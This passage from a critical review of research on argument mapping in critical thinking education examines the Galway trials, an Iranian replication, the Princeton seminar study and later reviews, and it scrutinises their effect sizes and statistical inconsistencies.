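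Dwyer had calculated that the study needed about 40 students in each group to detect a medium effect, but the three groups had only 81 students in total at the end. The trial could therefore have missed a moderate advantage for maps or for outlines. Dwyer also suggests that students didn't get the full benefit of mapping because they worked on paper, received little feedback and had far less practice than the semester van Gelder recommends. This is a fair explanation for the small improvement overall, but a less convincing one for why mapping didn't beat outlining, since the outlining students had the same amount of practice and feedback.

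### An online course and a puzzling total

In the next study, the course was online and no longer included an outlining group. Students watched two short lectures a week for six weeks, did exercises in van Gelder's mapping program Rationale or in PowerPoint, and received weekly feedback. Controls had no training. Of the 156 students who completed the first test, 74 (43 from the course and 31 controls) completed the second.

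Dwyer chose a new test, the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment (HCTA), partly because students can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. Test-takers read about 25 everyday situations and, for each one, write an answer before responding to more specific questions. In one situation, a dental student discovers that a classmate who will soon be treating patients gets drunk several times a week. Test-takers must define the problem in two ways, propose solutions to each and then rate other people's definitions.

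Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2012), in *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking*, report that students on the mapping course gained significantly more than controls, both in the total score and in argument analysis. The thesis agrees about argument analysis. There the mapping group rose from 22.67 to 24.30 while the controls fell from 22.00 to 21.00, so more than a third of the difference comes from the controls getting worse. But the thesis gives almost equal gains in the total:

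| Group | Total before | Total after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping course | 96.42 | 108.35 | 11.93 |
| No training | 87.55 | 98.58 | 11.03 |

A problem with the controls' total score on the first test probably explains the conflict. Their average total is 87.55, but their averages on the five parts of the test add up to 94.1. The standard deviation of that total is 24.72, while those of the other three totals are all close to 15. Some of the thesis's analyses of the separate parts include only 70 students, with three controls missing. If those three left most of the first test blank and the blanks counted as zeros, the controls' average total would be about 87. Adding up the averages for the parts gives gains of about 10.3 for the mapping group and 4.7 for the controls.

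The published result is therefore more believable than the total in the thesis. The difference of about 5.5 points is a d of roughly 0.4, slightly above the average of 0.30 for critical thinking instruction of all kinds. The study had no outlining group, so it can show only that the course as a whole helped. More than half of the students who took the first test also dropped out before the second. Students who completed at least half of the 24 exercises did not score significantly higher overall than those who completed fewer, which fits poorly with the Melbourne finding that students who practised more also gained more.

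### Reflective judgement

Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2015), in *The effects of argument mapping-infused critical thinking instruction on reflective judgement performance*, studied how students reason about questions with no certain answer. Students wrote answers to open-ended problems before the course, just after it and six months later, and trained assessors scored the complexity of their reasoning. The design and sample of 81 students match those of the earlier trial comparing mapping, outlining and no training, so this appears to be a new analysis of that trial, not an independent replication.

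In the thesis, reflective judgement did not change significantly over time or differ significantly between groups. For the 2015 paper, the researchers divided students by their disposition towards critical thinking, or how inclined they were to do it. Students in the mapping group with a low disposition improved between the first two tests. Those with a high disposition got worse, while the outlining and control groups improved.

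This is weak evidence that mapping suits students who don't usually think critically and hinders those who do. Splitting 81 students by both teaching method and disposition leaves small groups, in which a few unusual scores can create a pattern. The paper also describes disposition as a baseline measure, but according to the thesis, students filled in the questionnaire only after the course. If so, the training could have influenced which students counted as high or low in disposition.

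### Did an outside team find the same?

The closest follow-up to the recall experiments is *Effectiveness of computer-assisted argument mapping for comprehension, recall, and retention* (Eftekhari and Sotoudehnama, 2018), published in the language-learning journal *ReCALL*. The researchers randomly assigned 120 Iranian undergraduates studying English to learn mapping on a computer or with pen and paper. After 12 sessions, the students read a small or large map for 15 minutes, then took tests of recall and comprehension, and a retention test up to two weeks later.

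The computer group did better on all three. This is evidence against Harrell's view that how maps are produced doesn't matter, at least for students reading in a foreign language. The study doesn't replicate the Galway result, because both groups learned mapping and read maps, and nobody studied the argument as ordinary text.

Map size made no significant difference in the Iranian study, whereas Galway students recalled much less from the 50-claim argument than from the 30-claim one. The Iranian students had far more practice with maps, which may have helped them cope with the larger one. Dwyer and colleagues had suggested that a single introductory lecture was too little training for maps to improve comprehension or long-term recall. The twelve sessions in Iran would have been a good test of that idea if Eftekhari and Sotoudehnama had included a group that read text.

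## Princeton, 2013 to 2018, and the tests that followed

Dwyer thought the Galway students had too little practice to get the full benefit of mapping. Students at Princeton University got far more in a semester-long mapping seminar, which ran seven times between 2013 and 2017 with fifteen first-year students each time. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) compared these 105 students with 56 others, using a test the researchers considered much better than the CCTST.

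The study was only partly independent of Melbourne. Its first author, Simon Cullen, had come across argument maps there, as Noden recounts in Princeton's alumni magazine (*Mapping an Argument*, 2016). Another author, Eva van der Brugge, worked at Melbourne and had promoted van Gelder's program Rationale to other teachers (ter Berg and van der Brugge, 2013). But van Gelder was not an author, and the students and the test were new.

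### Inside the seminar

Each week students spent three hours in class, working in twos and threes to map excerpts from philosophers such as Judith Jarvis Thomson on abortion and Philippa Foot on killing and letting die. Three instructors walked around the room and helped. They rarely explained the readings, because they wanted students to work out the arguments for themselves.

For homework, students first filled in blank boxes in maps, and after four weeks they built whole maps from new texts. They could get help with a draft at a weekly session and revise it before handing it in. The instructors then wrote individual comments, often with a model answer. As at Melbourne, a common mistake was drawing linked premises as independent ones. Students saw no grades during the semester because the instructors thought grades would distract them from the comments.

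Students reported spending about 5.5 hours a week on homework, and the instructors planned for at least ten hours of practice a week, including class. Students on the six-week Galway course did only about nine hours of exercises in total.

Princeton's enrolment rules did not allow random assignment, so this was a quasi-experiment. The researchers looked for controls mainly among first-year students who had wanted to join the seminar but didn't get a place. According to Noden, 100 students wrote application essays for 15 places in the seminar's second year. These students are a better comparison group than students with no interest in the subject, and the controls had similar intended majors and admission test scores to the seminar students. However, the seminar students had still been selected, and the controls were the ones who agreed to sit two tests, most of whom were paid $20.

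The controls took ordinary Princeton courses and had no training in argument analysis, which makes them a no-instruction control group.

### The law school test

Both groups answered Logical Reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, at the start of the semester and again 85 days later. In a question of this kind, a student might read an argument that speed cameras have made a town safer because accidents fell the following year, then choose which of several statements would most weaken it. The test had two versions of equal difficulty, and the researchers randomly chose which one each student took first.

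| Group | Students | Pre-test (questions right) | Gain | Standard deviation of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | 105 | 15.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| No training | 56 | 17.4 | 0.48 | 3.2 |

The seminar students' scores rose by 2.1 questions more than the controls' did. Cullen and colleagues report this as an effect size (d) of 0.71, with a margin of error from 0.37 to 1.04, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

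The lead shrinks after adjustment for pre-test scores. In both groups, students who started one question lower tended to gain 0.4 of a question more. The seminar students started 1.5 questions lower than the controls, so they should have gained about 0.6 of a question more even if the seminar had no effect. Subtracting 0.6 from 2.1 leaves an adjusted difference of 1.5 questions, with a margin of error from 0.67 to 2.34. In Harrell's study the mapping students started ahead, so the same kind of adjustment increased their lead.

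The published pre-test figures are slightly inconsistent. Weighted by group size, the averages of 17.4 and 15.9 give an overall average of 16.4, but both the web and PDF versions of the article list 16.8. The article also describes the difference between the groups as not statistically significant (p = 0.152), but a gap of 1.5 questions among 161 students would give a p-value of about 0.03.

The significance test has 114 degrees of freedom. A test like this normally has two fewer degrees of freedom than students, so the figure fits 116 students, the total for the 56 controls and four seminar classes. The overall average and the test are probably left over from an analysis of fewer classes. The adjusted result fits the group averages in the table, so the error doesn't seem to affect it. But the groups probably did differ at the start, so 1.5 questions is the more cautious estimate of the seminar's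 effect.

The d of 0.71 is also hard to compare with other effect sizes because Cullen and colleagues appear to have divided the lead by the standard deviation of the gains, about 2.9 questions. The more usual divisor is the standard deviation of the scores, which was 4.1 on the pre-test. Dividing by 4.1 gives a d of about 0.5 for the raw lead and just under 0.4 for the adjusted one. Both are above the 0.30 average for critical thinking teaching of all kinds, but much closer to it than 0.71 is. Cullen had earlier made a larger claim in Noden's article, where he likened the improvement to about 15 IQ points, which is a full standard deviation.

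Effort could explain some of the lead. Van Gelder warns that motivation can greatly affect scores on these tests. The seminar students had spent a semester on a course they rated 4.9 out of 5, and may have wanted to show what they had learned. The controls had less reason to try hard the second time, though their average rose slightly.

### Essays from one class

Cullen and colleagues also compared essays by the 15 students in one seminar with 44 essays from a large introductory philosophy lecture course. Both courses used the same readings and essay topics for one unit. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay or what the study was about scored each one for three qualities on nine-point scales, then gave it a letter grade.

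| Quality | Seminar | Lecture course | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 6.7 | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 6.9 | 5.5 | 0.74 |
| Understanding | 7.5 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Grade point | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.97 |

The three quality scores combined give a d of 0.87, with a wide margin of error (0.26 to 1.48). This evidence is valuable because it comes from essays, which philosophy students have to write, and the test did not require anyone to draw a map. It also fits Harrell and Wetzel's finding that mapping students wrote better essays.

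This comparison is weaker than the LSAT one, however. The lecture students were not people who had missed out on the seminar, and nobody compared the two groups' writing beforehand, so the seminar students may have been better writers from the start. They also had much more help with their reading than students in a large lecture course usually get. The grader's three scores were so closely correlated that they amount to a single overall impression, and there was no second grader to check it against. Cullen and colleagues add that 81 per cent of the seminar essays scored higher than the average lecture-course essay. That must be an estimate from the d, because no whole number of essays out of 15 makes 81 per cent.

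### A smaller effect on a better test

Cullen and colleagues chose the LSAT because they distrusted the CCTST, the test used in most of the evidence for mapping. They cite studies showing that the CCTST's questions don't measure one consistent ability, that its two versions are not equally difficult, and that some questions are identical or only trivially changed between versions. The LSAT's questions are more reliable, and its scores predict how well students do at law school. LSAT scores also tend to stay stable when people retake the test, which makes a large gain more impressive.

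The measured gain from argument mapping depends heavily on the test used. *The Science of Assessing Critical Thinking* (Thomason, Murray and colleagues, 2012), the abstract of a talk, describes a grant to study how van Gelder's mapping techniques could improve critical thinking teaching. In 2013, Neil Thomason and colleagues delivered a final report to IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence. According to Cullen and colleagues, students took both the CCTST and the LSAT, and they repeated the earlier gains on the CCTST, but the effects on the LSAT were a third as large. If the CCTST gain was near van Gelder's average of 0.7, the LSAT gain would have been a little over 0.2.

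Cullen and colleagues suggest that the CCTST's poor quality may help explain the gap. Its inconsistent questions are a weaker candidate, because they add random noise, which widens the spread of scores and usually shrinks the effect size. Its repeated questions are a better one, because students may remember them or have thought about them since, which could raise their second scores. The CCTST may also be closer to what mapping courses teach. On either of the last two explanations, some of the Melbourne gain would not carry over to other kinds of reasoning.

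LSAT scores don't establish what students learned either. In the doctoral thesis *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, van der Brugge (2018) argues that most tests designed to measure critical thinking fall short of the standards for psychological tests, and that even those that measure something reliably may measure only intelligence or critical reading. Reading is a particular concern at Princeton, because the seminar students spent a semester on difficult philosophical prose and then took a test made up of dense short passages.

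### Why Princeton students gained more

The seminar students' own LSAT gain was 0.77, this time apparently measured against the spread of scores. That is about as large as the Melbourne gain on the CCTST and far larger than the slight LSAT improvement in Thomason's report.

The amount of practice is an obvious explanation. Van Gelder (2006) had argued in *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains* that students need a lot of good-quality practice, and that maps are the best setting for it. The Princeton students practiced a lot and had unusually close supervision, with three instructors for fifteen students. Few universities could afford that many instructors per student. Van Gelder's 2015 chapter describes the shortage of instructors with strong mapping skills as a key obstacle to wider use of the method.

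Good teaching techniques don't guarantee a large gain, though. Ter Berg and van der Brugge had described an experimental course that combined mapping with peer instruction, peer assessment and mastery learning, in which students move on only after mastering the current material. The course was probably part of the Melbourne Critical Thinking Project of 2011 and 2012, which tested whether combining mapping with proven teaching techniques could dramatically improve critical thinking. Van der Brugge's thesis describes the project's results as mixed. Van Gelder nevertheless conjectured in 2015 that such combinations could eventually produce gains of one to two standard deviations.

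The texts and the students may also have mattered. Cullen and colleagues point out that their students worked on real scholarship, while earlier courses often used highly simplified arguments. Real texts may have kept students more interested and prepared them better for the LSAT. The students were also very able and had competed for a place, so a similar seminar elsewhere might produce a smaller gain. Because all seven classes shared these features, the results can't show which mattered most.

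Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their Princeton study cannot separate the effect of visualization from that of an intensive, interactive course on argument analysis. A second seminar with the same texts, instructors and weekly comments, in which students wrote outlines instead of maps, could have separated the two. In Galway, where students who wrote outlines had matching lessons, mapping showed no clear advantage on the CCTST.

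Van der Brugge, who had worked on both the Melbourne project and the Princeton study, reached a similar view of how mapping works. The thesis finds a clearer case for mapping than for any other method of teaching critical thinking, but concludes that mapping probably works because it helps instructors teach. A map shows the instructor how a student has understood a text. If a student draws two linked premises as independent, the instructor can see the mistake and correct it, whereas a vague paragraph might hide it. If this is the main benefit, maps should help most in courses where someone has time to comment on them.

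### Diagrams against matched prose

In 2018, Cullen and colleagues said they were running laboratory experiments to isolate the effect of the diagrams. Beginners would learn argument analysis from either diagrams or prose examples, then read short arguments and answer multiple-choice questions about their structure, with the help of either a diagram or a matching verbal description. If both groups did equally well, the diagrams would have added nothing.

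No published results seem to have followed. Participants would have had the diagrams in front of them during the test, so even a clear result in favour of diagrams would have shown only that a diagram helps people see an argument's structure while they look at it. It would have left open whether they could then analyse new arguments without a diagram, as the Princeton students had to.

The closest available experiment, a pilot described in Cullen and Sharma's *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, measured bias instead. The researchers randomly assigned online participants in North America to read an argument for a wall on the US border with Mexico, either as a map or as prose with the same content. Opponents of the wall who read the prose rated the argument as less intelligent than supporters who read it did. This difference disappeared among map readers, and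 opponents who read the map rated the argument higher than opponents who read the prose (d = 0.63, with a margin of error from 0.20 to 1.1).

To check whether people were simply impressed by the look of a map, Cullen and Sharma then rearranged the claims into a diagram that looked similar but contained no argument. Opponents of the wall gave it an average rating of 3.6 and supporters 4.8, much the same pattern as with prose. The map's effect therefore probably came from how it arranged the argument.

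Participants rated a jumble about as highly as a coherent passage, so the ratings may be a poor guide to how well they understood what they read. They also took a comprehension quiz, but the report doesn't give their scores. The report covers a single argument, though Cullen and Sharma planned to repeat the experiment with others. It also covers many outcomes, including some for subgroups, which increases the risk of chance findings.

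### From 2023 to 2026

Later studies have rarely included the kind of control group missing from the Princeton study. *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping* (Crudele and Raffaghelli, 2023) reports on a mapping course for undergraduates in Italy, taught over four days, partly in person and partly online. The students took three tests, and their text comprehension and critical thinking improved from the first to the last. The study had no control group, so familiarity with the tasks could explain some of the improvement. It also used text comprehension and argumentation skills as a proxy for critical thinking, so the two improvements are not independent evidence.

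*Charting the field* (2025) reviewed 45 studies of argument visualization in higher education. Twenty-six of the studies had fewer than 50 participants, and only 13 had more than 100. The most common setting was English as a foreign language, with eight studies, while philosophy had three. The reviewers called for large randomized trials with standard tests.

Their count of research designs warrants some caution because they classify 34 of the studies as quasi-experiments and have no category for randomized experiments, although the 2013 Galway paper and Eftekhari and Sotoudehnama's study, both of which they include, assigned students at random. They also credit Harrell with a study of 180 students on English translation courses, apparently confusing Harrell's work with a 2016 study by Eftekhari and colleagues. The review describes what researchers have studied but doesn't judge the quality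 of each study or pool the effects, so it provides no new estimate of how well argument mapping works. Schoute and Alexander's review from the same year found similar weaknesses in critical thinking research generally.

*Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (2026) describes a classroom trial of writing software that lets students lay out claims, evidence and counterarguments visually. Students often edited these layouts while drafting and revising, and rated them very helpful in surveys. One student said the flow chart made it easier to see where each point was leading. Because the evidence comes from interviews, usage records and surveys, it can show that students found the diagrams useful, but not whether they reasoned or wrote better than they would have with an outline.
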